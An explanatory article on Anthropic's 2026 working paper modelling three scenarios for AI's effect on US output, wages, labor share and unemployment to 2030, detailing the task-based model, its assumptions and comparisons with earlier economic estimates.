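# Anthropic's economic scenarios for transformative AI: the September 2026 model of the US economy to 2030

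## What Anthropic published and the economics needed to read it

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published a set of scenarios for how AI could change the US economy by the start of 2030. The working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns assumptions about AI into paths for output, wages and unemployment, and applies it to three cases: modest, substantial and extreme change. An interactive web tool, *What will our economic future look like?*, runs the same model on assumptions that visitors enter. Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect of AI.

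The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic formed from three of its research teams. One team tests the limits of what its AI systems can do, another studies how people use them, and the third tracks their effect on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute. Two of the paper's five authors are professors on leave. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, heads the institute's work on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. Charles I. Jones, of Stanford, studies how new ideas drive growth, and co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Peter McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics. Szymon Sacher and Tess Cotter designed and ran the survey.

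Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper studies. According to the paper, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the company's, and they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Some of the outside economists who commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT, have published much smaller estimates of AI's effect or argued against the larger ones. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

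Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. They want to make it possible to compare the consequences of different assumptions, and they think the evidence so far rules out none of the three scenarios. Clark, who is not an author, says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that he expects the technology to improve very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly.

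These are the main results for the start of 2030. The "no-AI path" is the course the economy would follow without AI, with output growing 2 percent a year.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the past year, percent | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labor share, percent of national income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
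| Unemployment rate, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Anthropic compares the modest scenario to the arrival of the internet and places the substantial one above both the internet and the railroad. The extreme scenario has no precedent, and the company thinks it would probably require self-improving AI systems and fast adoption.

### Reading the results

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The table has two rows for it, one for its level and one for its growth rate. If US output in 2024 is set at 100, it reaches 112.7 by the start of 2030 without AI. It reaches 114.5 in the modest scenario, which is 1.6 percent more, or roughly ten months of ordinary growth, and 149.3 in the extreme scenario. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts the same paths in dollars. GDP in January 2030 is $33.56 trillion without AI and $34.10, $36.34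 and $44.44 trillion in the three scenarios.

The growth rate describes the end of the period, and it can be far above the average for the whole period. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 percent a year, and growth reaches 15.4 percent only in the final twelve months. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

Most of the model's other results are also gaps from the no-AI path, and they are easy to misread because that path slopes upward. In the substantial scenario, the pay of cognitive workers (people in management, professional, sales and office jobs) ends 0.3 percent below its no-AI path. But without AI, wages in the model would grow 1.67 percent a year after inflation, so these workers still earn over 5 percent more at the start of 2030 than in mid-2026. Wages for knowledge workers "don't rise" in this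 scenario, according to Anthropic's tool, and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that they stall. Both descriptions fit pay relative to the no-AI path, but pay itself rises.

The paper expresses large changes in natural logarithms, which allow effects that multiply to be added instead. A change in logs, measured in "log points", is ln(new/old). For small changes this is almost the same as the percentage change (a 2 percent rise is 0.0198), but the difference grows as changes get larger. In the substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by 0.45 log points on each piece of work done with it. Since e to the power 0.45 is 1.57, productivity on that work rises 57 percent and its cost falls 36 percent.

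The growth rates in the table are also log changes, but the difference from ordinary percentage increases matters only for the largest, where a log change of 0.154 is an increase of about 16.6 percent. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas happened to use the same rate in an essay Nolan reports. They dismissed forecasts of double-digit growth in the coming decade, pointing out that an economy growing 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. The extreme scenario ends when growth reaches that rate, so it does not imply that the economy will become a hundred times richer.

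An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. The elasticity of capital supply matters more than any other for the split between wages and profits. In the model, it is 3, so when the price of renting capital (machines, buildings, computers and the like) rises 1 percent, the capital stock grows 3 percent.

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the model it starts at 60 percent, and owners of capital receive the other 40. Workers' total pay can rise even as their share falls, if output grows fast enough. In the substantial scenario, output is 108.3 dollars for every 100 dollars on the no-AI path, and the labor share is 56.1 percent, so workers receive a little under 61 dollars, compared with 60 without AI. The starting value of 60 percent is a convention. Brown cites a measure of the US labor share that fell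 to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so the size of the fall in each scenario is a better guide than the level.

Measured TFP, total factor productivity, is the growth in output that more labor and more capital do not explain. Economists subtract the growth of each input, weighted by its share of income:

TFP growth = GDP growth − 0.6 × labor growth − 0.4 × capital growth

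On the no-AI path, GDP and capital both grow 2 percent a year and the labor force grows 0.33 percent. Labor contributes 0.2 percentage points of GDP growth and capital contributes 0.8, which leaves 1 percent a year for growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP gains are smaller than GDP gains in all three scenarios because AI also draws in more capital. Anyone comparing forecasts therefore has to check whether a number refers to TFP or GDP.

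### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The model treats a job as a collection of tasks, and technology acts on those tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse, who does rounds, draws blood, triages incoming patients, charts vital signs and orders supplies for the ward. AI cannot bathe a patient, so that task stays the same. It can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation. It may chart vital signs by itself, which is automation. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients. The nurse still has a job, but with a different mix of tasks.

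The nursing example doesn't quite fit the model. The model divides all workers into cognitive occupations and all other occupations, and AI directly affects only the cognitive group. That group includes healthcare practitioners, among them registered nurses. Yet further down the same web page, nursing appears with electrical work as a less exposed job that a displaced coder might move into. Any two-way split will produce cases like this, and the authors acknowledge that exposure varies widely within each group.

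Economists developed the task approach well before the current wave of AI. Korinek and colleagues take the formal structure from Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described an economy in which either workers or machines can perform each task. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described occupations by the tasks they involve. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added the accounting used throughout the Anthropic model, in which automation displaces workers from old tasks and the creation of new tasks replaces some of the lost work.

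Korinek and colleagues divide each task into instances. If the task is reviewing contracts, each contract reviewed is one instance. A law firm may use AI for some reviews and not for others, so AI can spread through a task gradually. By 2030 AI performs, alone or with a worker, 4 percent of all task instances in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one.

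### Where the scenarios sit among earlier estimates

The authors chose the scenarios to span the published range, which was already very wide between 2023 and 2025.

Acemoglu's estimate was near the bottom of the range. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used a task model, multiplying the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on them. According to MIT Sloan's summary, he expected AI to do only about 5 percent of tasks profitably within ten years. On that basis he put the gain in TFP at no more than 0.66 percent over the decade, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the matching GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent. The modest scenario reaches nearly the same numbers, with TFP up 0.7 percent and GDP up 1.6 percent, but it does so by the start of 2030, six years after the model's base year of 2024, so even this cautious scenario is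 somewhat faster than Acemoglu's estimate.

Korinek and colleagues also place the OECD's estimates near the modest scenario, but this is true only of the lower estimates. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in countries with high exposure to it, such as the United States. The modest scenario adds 0.4 points to GDP growth in its last year and less before that. An economy at the top of the OECD range would be well on the way to the substantial scenario.

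The substantial scenario reaches about the level implied by forecasts that banks and consultancies issued in 2023. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year for ten years, once adoption was widespread. The McKinsey Global Institute made a similar forecast. Over five or six years, 1.5 points a year adds up to 8 or 9 percent, close to the scenario's 8.3 percent. But Goldman's economists expected a steady addition each year, whereas growth in the substantial scenario is still accelerating in 2030, when it is 3.4 points above normal.

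The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, looks misplaced alongside Goldman and McKinsey, where Korinek and colleagues list it. Its *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's method and projected about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is much nearer to his estimate.

The comparisons for the extreme scenario come from a separate literature on growth after AI can do most of what people do. One example is GATE, a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that under GATE's default settings world output grows more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of all tasks. After they added obstacles, including cautious investors and workers who cannot switch tasks, growth was still 12 percent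 when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They called the default timetable's 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI can affect half of the economy's tasks and growth is 15.4 percent, which is modest compared with GATE's default results. Korinek and colleagues also mention "AI 2027", a 2025 narrative scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over the work of AI research. The same literature includes Korinek's earlier work with Donghyun Suh, which an Anthropic policy paper cites for scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse. That outcome is harsher for workers than any of the three scenarios here, since the average wage in the new model ends above its no-AI path even in the extreme case.

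### The model in outline

The model solves 44 equations in 44 unknowns for each month, but most of the reasoning runs in one direction. It starts with assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how much of that work people do with AI, how large the gain is each time, how often AI replaces the worker, and how many new human tasks appear as AI takes over old ones.

In the model, AI raises output by making tasks cheaper. How much of the additional income reaches workers depends on how readily the economy can add capital. If new machines and data centers are slow to arrive, the owners of existing ones earn more and wages gain less.

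Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of workers at the start. As AI takes over some of the tasks in these occupations, demand for labor shifts toward construction, care, transport and the other jobs that AI does not directly affect. Cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone in their old occupation, and finding a job in a new one takes time, so unemployment rises while workers move.

Research plays a minor role in the model. The economy spends a set share of GDP on it, 3.5 percent in 2024, so when AI raises GDP it also raises the research budget, and the resulting ideas make labor more productive. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent above its no-AI path in the extreme scenario, and less in the others.

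## The five assumptions about AI that define each scenario

A small bookkeeping office can illustrate the model's assumptions about AI. Its bookkeepers enter invoices, chase late payments, answer clients' questions and occasionally visit a warehouse to count stock.

The affected share (m) is the fraction of this work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect. It includes the invoices and the emails but not the stock count. Diffusion (d) is how often people use AI where they could. If a hundred invoices arrive and the office uses AI on ten of them, d is 0.10. The gain per instance (a) is how much AI lowers the cost of processing each of those ten, measured in logs. The automation share (ψ) is the fraction of the ten that AI handles without a bookkeeper. The reinstatement ratio (ρ) is the amount of new human work that appears for each unit of work AI takes over. If AI takes over two tasks and one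 new task appears, such as investigating entries the software flags as suspicious, ρ is 0.5.

Korinek and colleagues give the five inputs these values:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion (d) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per instance (a), in logs | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
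| Automation share (ψ) | same as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | same as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three scenarios start from the same values of m and d. The other inputs already differ in mid-2026, so the scenarios rest on somewhat different assumptions about the present as well as the future.

### How much work AI can affect

The starting value of 0.14 comes from records of how people use Claude. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined three sources into a measure called observed exposure. The first is O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. The second is a set of ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a task takes. The third is Anthropic's own data on which of these tasks people use Claude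 for at work.

A task counts as covered if the raters thought it feasible and it has enough work-related use. It gets full weight if Claude does the task and half weight if Claude only assists. Massenkoff and McCrory, who also co-wrote the scenarios paper, then average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers reach 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero. Korinek and colleagues find average coverage of 0.22 in cognitive occupations, 0.01 in all other occupations and 0.14 overall.

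Observed exposure is much smaller than what the raters thought possible. According to the ratings, language models could speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, while Anthropic found that Claude covered 33 percent. The raters considered authorizing drug refills fully feasible, but Massenkoff and McCrory saw no one using Claude for it. Legal limits, missing software and the need to check the output can keep people from using AI on a task it could do.

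The starting value describes where people already use AI, but the 2030 values describe where it could feasibly be used. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 as the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of the range allowed by the Eloundou ratings, which date from early 2023. Even the extreme scenario's affected share requires little that those raters thought was beyond 2023 language models with suitable software around them. Much of the rise in m therefore comes from people starting to use AI for work it could already speed up.

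The authors call 0.14 conservative because it counts assistive use at half weight and rare uses as zero, and because the usage data stop in November 2025. The half weight seems ill-suited to the scenarios model. Massenkoff and McCrory wanted to measure the risk of displacement, so it made sense for them to discount assistance. The scenarios model counts a task as fully affected even if AI only assists the worker, and then uses the automation share to divide affected tasks into automated and assisted ones.

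The affected share is supposed to weight tasks by pay, but the 0.14 figure weights the two group averages by number of workers, which is another reason to think it is low. Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more than those with no exposure, so weighting by pay would probably raise the share. It would probably also raise the ceiling on m, 0.624, which is the cognitive occupations' share of employment. The model starts with everyone earning the same wage, so within it the two weightings give the same result.

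### How often people use it

Nobody measures diffusion directly. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 18 percent of firms were using AI in late 2025, but it counts a firm as a user whether AI writes all of its letters or only a few.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports firms' answers to extra questions that the bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used generative AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms, and most of those firms limited that use to three or fewer tasks. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the 18 percent of firms that used it employed 32 percent of workers.

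Korinek and colleagues lowered d to 0.10 because firms that adopt AI use it on few tasks, and on only some instances of each. They give no formula for this step, but 0.10 would follow if firms with AI, which employ 32 percent of workers, used it on just under a third of the instances where it could help. That fraction is a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

Other surveys could justify a higher starting value. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) includes a survey of individuals in which 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 33 percent in August 2024. TechInformed cites an Atlanta Fed estimate that 78 percent of the labor force works at firms that have adopted AI. None of these figures is a share of task instances either, and they differ partly because they measure different things.

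Even the wording of a survey question makes a large difference to measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. When it asked instead about use in any business function, the figure rose to 18 percent. It stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

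The 2030 values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are assumptions. The authors weighed the fast spread of chatbots against older technologies that took decades to spread, such as hybrid corn and electric motors.

### How much each use saves

Suppose a bookkeeper's time on one set of accounts costs $100. With AI, the same work costs $74 at a gain of 0.30, $64 at 0.45 and $45 at 0.80. These savings correspond to productivity increases of 35, 57 and roughly 120 percent. The model applies the same gain whether AI helps the bookkeeper or does the accounts alone, so even in the extreme scenario, fully automated accounts would still cost $45.

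There are two very different kinds of evidence on this number. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average estimated time saving was 80 percent. If a task takes a fifth of the time, the log gain is ln(5), or about 1.6.

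The researchers tested how well Claude estimates the time tasks take, using 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, since Claude saw only a title and a description. The bigger problem is that the 80 percent figure leaves out work done after the conversation ends, such as an hour someone may spend checking and repairing what Claude wrote.

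Controlled trials can include it, and they have found smaller savings. Anthropic lists savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent (0.82, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.15 in logs), and some trials in which AI slowed people down. Korinek and colleagues drew on field trials and on firms at the frontier of AI use, including Anthropic, and chose starting gains of 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of the estimate from conversations.

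This looks like a sensible middle value, but the range is wide. No scenario covers the possibility that the typical gain is 0.15 once people have checked the work. The extreme scenario's 0.80 for 2030 is about the gain already measured in the best of those trials, but in the scenario it must be the average across half of the economy's labor tasks. The modest scenario keeps the gain at 0.30 throughout, which means that three and a half more years of AI development do not change how much a typical use saves.

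### Automation and new tasks

The evidence on automation also comes mostly from Anthropic. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) sorted Claude use into automation, where the user hands over the task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work back and forth. Automation made up about half of conversations in the Claude app and about three quarters of use on the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that augmentation had risen slightly, to just over half of conversations in the app.

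The modest scenario's automation share of 0.50 resembles chat use today, and the substantial scenario's 0.75 is close to the API figure. The extreme scenario's 0.90 would mean that people normally hand work to AI agents, which carry out long jobs by themselves.

However, automation has a broader meaning in the Anthropic data than in the model. If a manager asks Claude for a memo, then edits it and sends it, the conversation probably counts as automation. In the model, an automated instance needs no worker. The Census evidence also suggests a lower automated share. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of the firms with AI used it only to assist with tasks, and 2 percent had cut jobs because of it. These figures count firms rather than task instances, but they are hard to reconcile with half of all AI use replacing a worker.

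It is also unclear whether more use brings more automation. Anthropic found that in countries where people use Claude more, they tend to use it more collaboratively, even after accounting for differences in their tasks. This finding compares countries at one time, so it doesn't show what happens as AI improves.

Korinek and colleagues draw on a history of automation by Acemoglu and Restrepo for their assumptions about new tasks. In the United States between 1947 and 1987, new tasks for workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones, a ratio of about 1. Between 1987 and 2017, the ratio was about 0.5. The modest scenario continues the later ratio, and no scenario returns to the earlier one. The substantial scenario has one new task for every four that AI automates, and the extreme scenario has none.

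In the model, new tasks appear in cognitive occupations, and workers start on them immediately. In practice, managers might take a year to notice that they need someone to audit their software, for example.

### The scenarios in plain terms

Multiplying m by d gives the fraction of the economy's task instances that involve AI. It is 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4 percent in mid-2026. By 2030 it is 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent in the modest scenario, 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent in the substantial one and 0.50 × 0.60 = 30 percent in the extreme one. The automation share and the reinstatement ratio then determine what happens to the human part of that work:

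| Percent of the economy's labor tasks, 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done by a worker with AI | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Done by AI alone | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| New human tasks | 1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Net loss of human tasks | 1 | 6.8 | 27 |

People do about the same amount of work with AI's help in every scenario, so nearly all the additional AI use in the substantial and extreme scenarios is automation. AI use is 7.5 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net loss of human tasks is 27 times as large.

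In the modest scenario, AI can affect about a third of cognitive work, and people use it one time in five. When they do, it saves them about a quarter of the cost. Half of this use helps a worker, and people get one new task for every two that AI takes over. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the work thought this scenario understates what the data already show.

In the substantial scenario, AI could be used for about half of cognitive work. People use it for two fifths of that work, so four fifths of all cognitive work is still done without it. A typical office would look familiar, although software would handle some of its routine work from start to finish.

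In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 80 percent of cognitive work and is used in nearly half of the work that cognitive workers did in 2025. In 90 percent of those cases, it works without human help. Anthropic describes this as a world where AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work. That is a much stronger condition than the one used for the feasibility ratings behind m, which is only that AI could halve the time a task takes. Some reviewers thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

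All five assumptions change together across the three scenarios. Where AI spreads further, it also saves more, automates more and creates fewer new tasks, and displaced workers find it harder to change occupation. None of the scenarios has AI that becomes very capable but mostly assists people, although the model can represent it. It is therefore hard to tell from the scenarios alone how much of an outcome comes from AI being powerful and how much from it replacing people.

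### Why the scenarios stay close until 2028

The affected share and diffusion both follow a logistic curve, the S-shape that economists often use for the spread of a technology. Growth is slow at first because there are few users, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt. For the affected share, the formula is

m(t) = 0.624 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

where 0.624 is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which m reaches half of it, and κ (kappa) sets how steep the curve is. Once the authors have a value for mid-2026 and another for the start of 2030, three and a half years later, only one slope fits. In the substantial scenario m goes from 0.14 to 0.30:

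κ = (1/3.5) × ln[(0.624 − 0.14)/0.14 × 0.30/(0.624 − 0.30)] = (1/3.5) × ln(3.20) = 0.33 a year

In mid-2026, AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's labor tasks, and another 48.4 percent remain below the ceiling, so the ratio of the first share to the second is 0.29. With a slope of 0.33, this ratio grows by about 39 percent a year and reaches 0.93 by 2030. The slope is 0.14 in the modest scenario and 0.75 in the extreme one. Diffusion has a ceiling of 100 percent, and its slopes are 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74, from the modest scenario to the extreme one.

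Neither curve is very steep by itself. In the substantial scenario, m rises by 3.6 percentage points a year at first and by 5.2 points a year at the end. The combined effect grows faster because the model multiplies m by d, and then by a gain that is also growing. In the extreme scenario, m rises 3.6-fold and d rises sixfold, so AI's share of task instances rises 21-fold, and the growing gain brings the combined increase to 38-fold. The combined effect rises 11-fold in the substantial scenario and not quite threefold in the modest one.

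These slopes give the following paths for AI's share of task instances:

| m × d, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |

AI use in the modest and extreme scenarios differs by about 5 points at the start of 2028 and by 26 points two years later. For any two of the scenarios, about a fifth of the eventual gap in AI use has opened by the start of 2028, so Korinek and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they put almost all of the divergence after 2027.

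The scenarios diverge late because the authors fix a common start, choose the end points and connect them with curves that bend upward for most of the period. Adoption surveys from 2026 are therefore of little use for telling the scenarios apart. At the start of 2027, diffusion is 0.11 in the modest scenario, 0.13 in the substantial one and 0.14 in the extreme one. A change in the wording of the Census question moved measured adoption by 8 points. The authors still think it may become clearer within a year or two which scenario the economy is heading toward.

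### What rests on data, and what rests on Claude

Only the 0.14 comes more or less directly from a dataset. The starting value of d is a judgment informed by a survey, and the starting gains are choices within the range of the trials' results. Chat data support an automation share near 0.50, and historical evidence supports a reinstatement ratio of 0.5. All the other values are assumptions, including every value of m and d for 2030.

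Because the measure uses Claude as a stand-in for all AI, a task that people do mainly with another company's assistant can score zero, which pushes m down. Software development is the most common use of Claude in every country Anthropic examined, so the measure is probably better at detecting AI use among programmers than among lawyers or sales staff. This matters less here because the model groups all cognitive occupations together and uses only their average. Korinek and colleagues also point out that other surveys find generative AI use concentrated in the same occupations.

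The average is the least supported part, though. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge judgment calls at every step, such as how much use is enough and how much assistance should count. They are reassured that different choices rank jobs in almost the same order, and a ranking is enough to compare more and less exposed workers. But the scenarios model depends on the average itself, which can be twice as high under one measure as under another that ranks every job identically.

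An error in the starting point would mostly affect the timing of growth. If the affected share and diffusion were both 0.20 in mid-2026, and the substantial scenario's 2030 values were unchanged, AI's share of task instances would rise by about 3 points in the final year instead of nearly 5. GDP in 2030 would be about the same, but more of the gain would have come by mid-2026, and growth in the final year would be below the paper's 5.4 percent.

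## How cheaper tasks raise output and the average wage

The five assumptions about AI determine how much cheaper tasks become and who does them. GDP and wages in the model also depend on how tasks combine into output and how readily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage can end 9 percent below its no-AI path or 30 percent above it, depending only on how easily the capital stock grows.

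### Tasks that depend on each other

Korinek and colleagues treat output (Y) as a combination of every task instance in the economy:

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the amount of instance i that the economy produces, and ωᵢ is that instance's share of all spending in 2024. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily buyers switch from one task to another when relative prices change. The paper sets it at 0.5, and at that value the formula becomes much simpler:

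Y = 1 / Σ (ωᵢ² / yᵢ)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which depends most on the scarcest items. Suppose a builder's output depends equally on design and construction. If design becomes ten times as plentiful and construction stays the same, output rises by 82 percent. Even with unlimited design, output only doubles. Economists call such tasks complements, because each is worth more when there is plenty of the other.

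The same property also affects what people buy. In the substantial scenario, AI cuts the cost of a set of accounts from $100 to $64, and clients want about 25 percent more accounts relative to other things. Their spending on accounts still falls by 20 percent. The tasks that AI makes cheaper therefore become a smaller share of the economy, and the tasks it has not touched become a larger one.

The value of 0.5 goes back to an estimate by Humlum for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Above 1, the pattern reverses, and people spend more on whatever becomes cheaper, so gains from AI build on themselves. The authors chose a value that gives fairly cautious growth estimates, though one of them, Jones, has assumed an even lower value in work with Christopher Tonetti.

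The formula applies the same elasticity to two instances of one task as to two unrelated tasks, so a contract review by a lawyer and one by AI are no closer substitutes than a contract review and a roof repair. This is odd, since most clients would presumably consider the two reviews closer substitutes. But the assumption lets human and AI work coexist in the model, so cheap AI reviews don't displace the lawyer's, and AI spreads only at the rate set in the scenario.

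Within a single instance, by contrast, labor and capital are perfect substitutes, so the cheaper one does the work. Capital here includes AI systems and the computers they run on. Which is cheaper depends on the wage and the rental price of capital, each adjusted for productivity at the task. When a scenario automates an instance, the model raises capital's productivity just enough to make capital cheaper than the worker by the gain a.

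A firm could hand an automated task back to a worker if capital became expensive enough. In the substantial scenario, the rental price of capital would have to rise relative to the wage by more than 0.45 in logs for that to happen, but it rises by less than 0.03.

### From task savings to productivity

A result called Hulten's theorem, which dates from 1978, gives a quick way to add up the savings. If the cost of something falls, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the size of that fall multiplied by the item's share of total spending. In this model,

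TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is there because m counts only labor's tasks, which make up 60 percent of costs. For the substantial scenario in 2030, the formula gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. AI performs 12 percent of labor's task instances, which account for 7.2 percent of all spending, and it makes each of them 0.45 log points cheaper.

This simple sum works even though people and machines move between tasks as tasks become cheaper. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth about the same everywhere, so moving it from one task to another adds almost nothing to output beyond the direct saving. The theorem requires constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and competitive markets, and the model assumes both. Acemoglu's much smaller estimate of AI's effect uses the same theorem, so the difference between the two papers'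 productivity estimates comes from the numbers used in it.

The formula does not include the automation share because the model applies the same gain whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. Automation affects who receives the gain, and it affects GDP by changing how much capital the economy needs.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. As AI makes tasks cheaper, they take up less of total spending, so further savings on them matter less. In the substantial scenario, the theorem gives a TFP gain of 0.032 and the exact equations give 0.029. In the extreme scenario, they give 0.144 and 0.122. Faster research adds a little to the gain in both scenarios. Cheaper tasks can also raise productivity only so far. If AI did its 12 percent of task instances in the substantial scenario at no cost, TFP would rise by only 16 percent, because the other 88 percent of labor's work would cost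 as much as before.

TFP accounts for only about 3 points of the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent GDP gain. Extra capital adds a little over 5 points, because the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger and capital earns 40 percent of income at the start. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. More than half of the growth from AI in this scenario therefore depends on investment in machines, data centers and other capital.

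### How workers and owners of capital divide the gain

All income in the model goes either to workers or to owners of capital. If the economy becomes more productive, at least one of the two must earn more per unit: a higher wage per worker or a higher rental price per machine. Korinek and colleagues write this as

0.6 × wage change + 0.4 × rental price change ≈ TFP gain

with all changes in logs. To see where the rule comes from, write the growth of income in two ways. It equals TFP growth plus the weighted growth of labor and capital. It also equals the weighted growth of wages and rental prices plus the same weighted growth of labor and capital. The growth of labor and capital appears on both sides and cancels.

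If the rental price stayed the same, the whole gain would go to wages. In the substantial scenario, they would rise by 0.032/0.6 = 0.054, or about 5.5 percent. But the rental price ends 4.6 percent above its no-AI level, so wages rise much less.

For example, an economy might produce $100 a year, with $60 going to wages and $40 to the owners of capital. The capital is worth $348 and rents for 11.5 percent of its value a year, of which 5 points cover wear and tear and 6.5 are the owners' net return. AI then lets the same workers and machines produce another $3.24 a year. The rental price rises to about 12 percent, so the owners collect an extra $1.84 on their existing capital. That leaves $1.40 for workers, a raise of 2.3 percent.

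The exact solution gives 1.9 percent. The dollar example's result is slightly too high because it uses the larger estimate of the TFP gain and keeps capital's weight at 40 percent, even though capital's share of income is growing. The paper's main results, which also account for unemployment and slow-moving wages, show an average wage gain of 2.1 percent.

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, explain why many economists expect new technology to raise the average wage. They assume a constant interest rate, competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Total wages are then what remains of output after firms pay for capital and materials. New technology raises output, and because the interest rate is constant, each additional machine adds just enough to cover its own cost. The whole gain therefore goes to workers, which raises the average wage, though some workers can still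 lose.

With more than one kind of good, Caselli and Manning's result also requires that the price of investment goods, such as machinery, not rise relative to the price of consumer goods. They found that most data support this condition. If new technology raised the interest rate, their equation would subtract the higher payments to existing capital, as the dollar example does. They saw no clear reason to expect such a rise and treated it as hypothetical.

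*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) gives a reason why automation would permanently raise the return on capital. In its model, fortunes don't last forever. People die, heirs spend what they inherit and businesses fail, so households have to keep rebuilding the nation's wealth out of their earnings. Automation increases the demand for capital relative to those earnings, and households will keep saving that much more only if the return stays higher.

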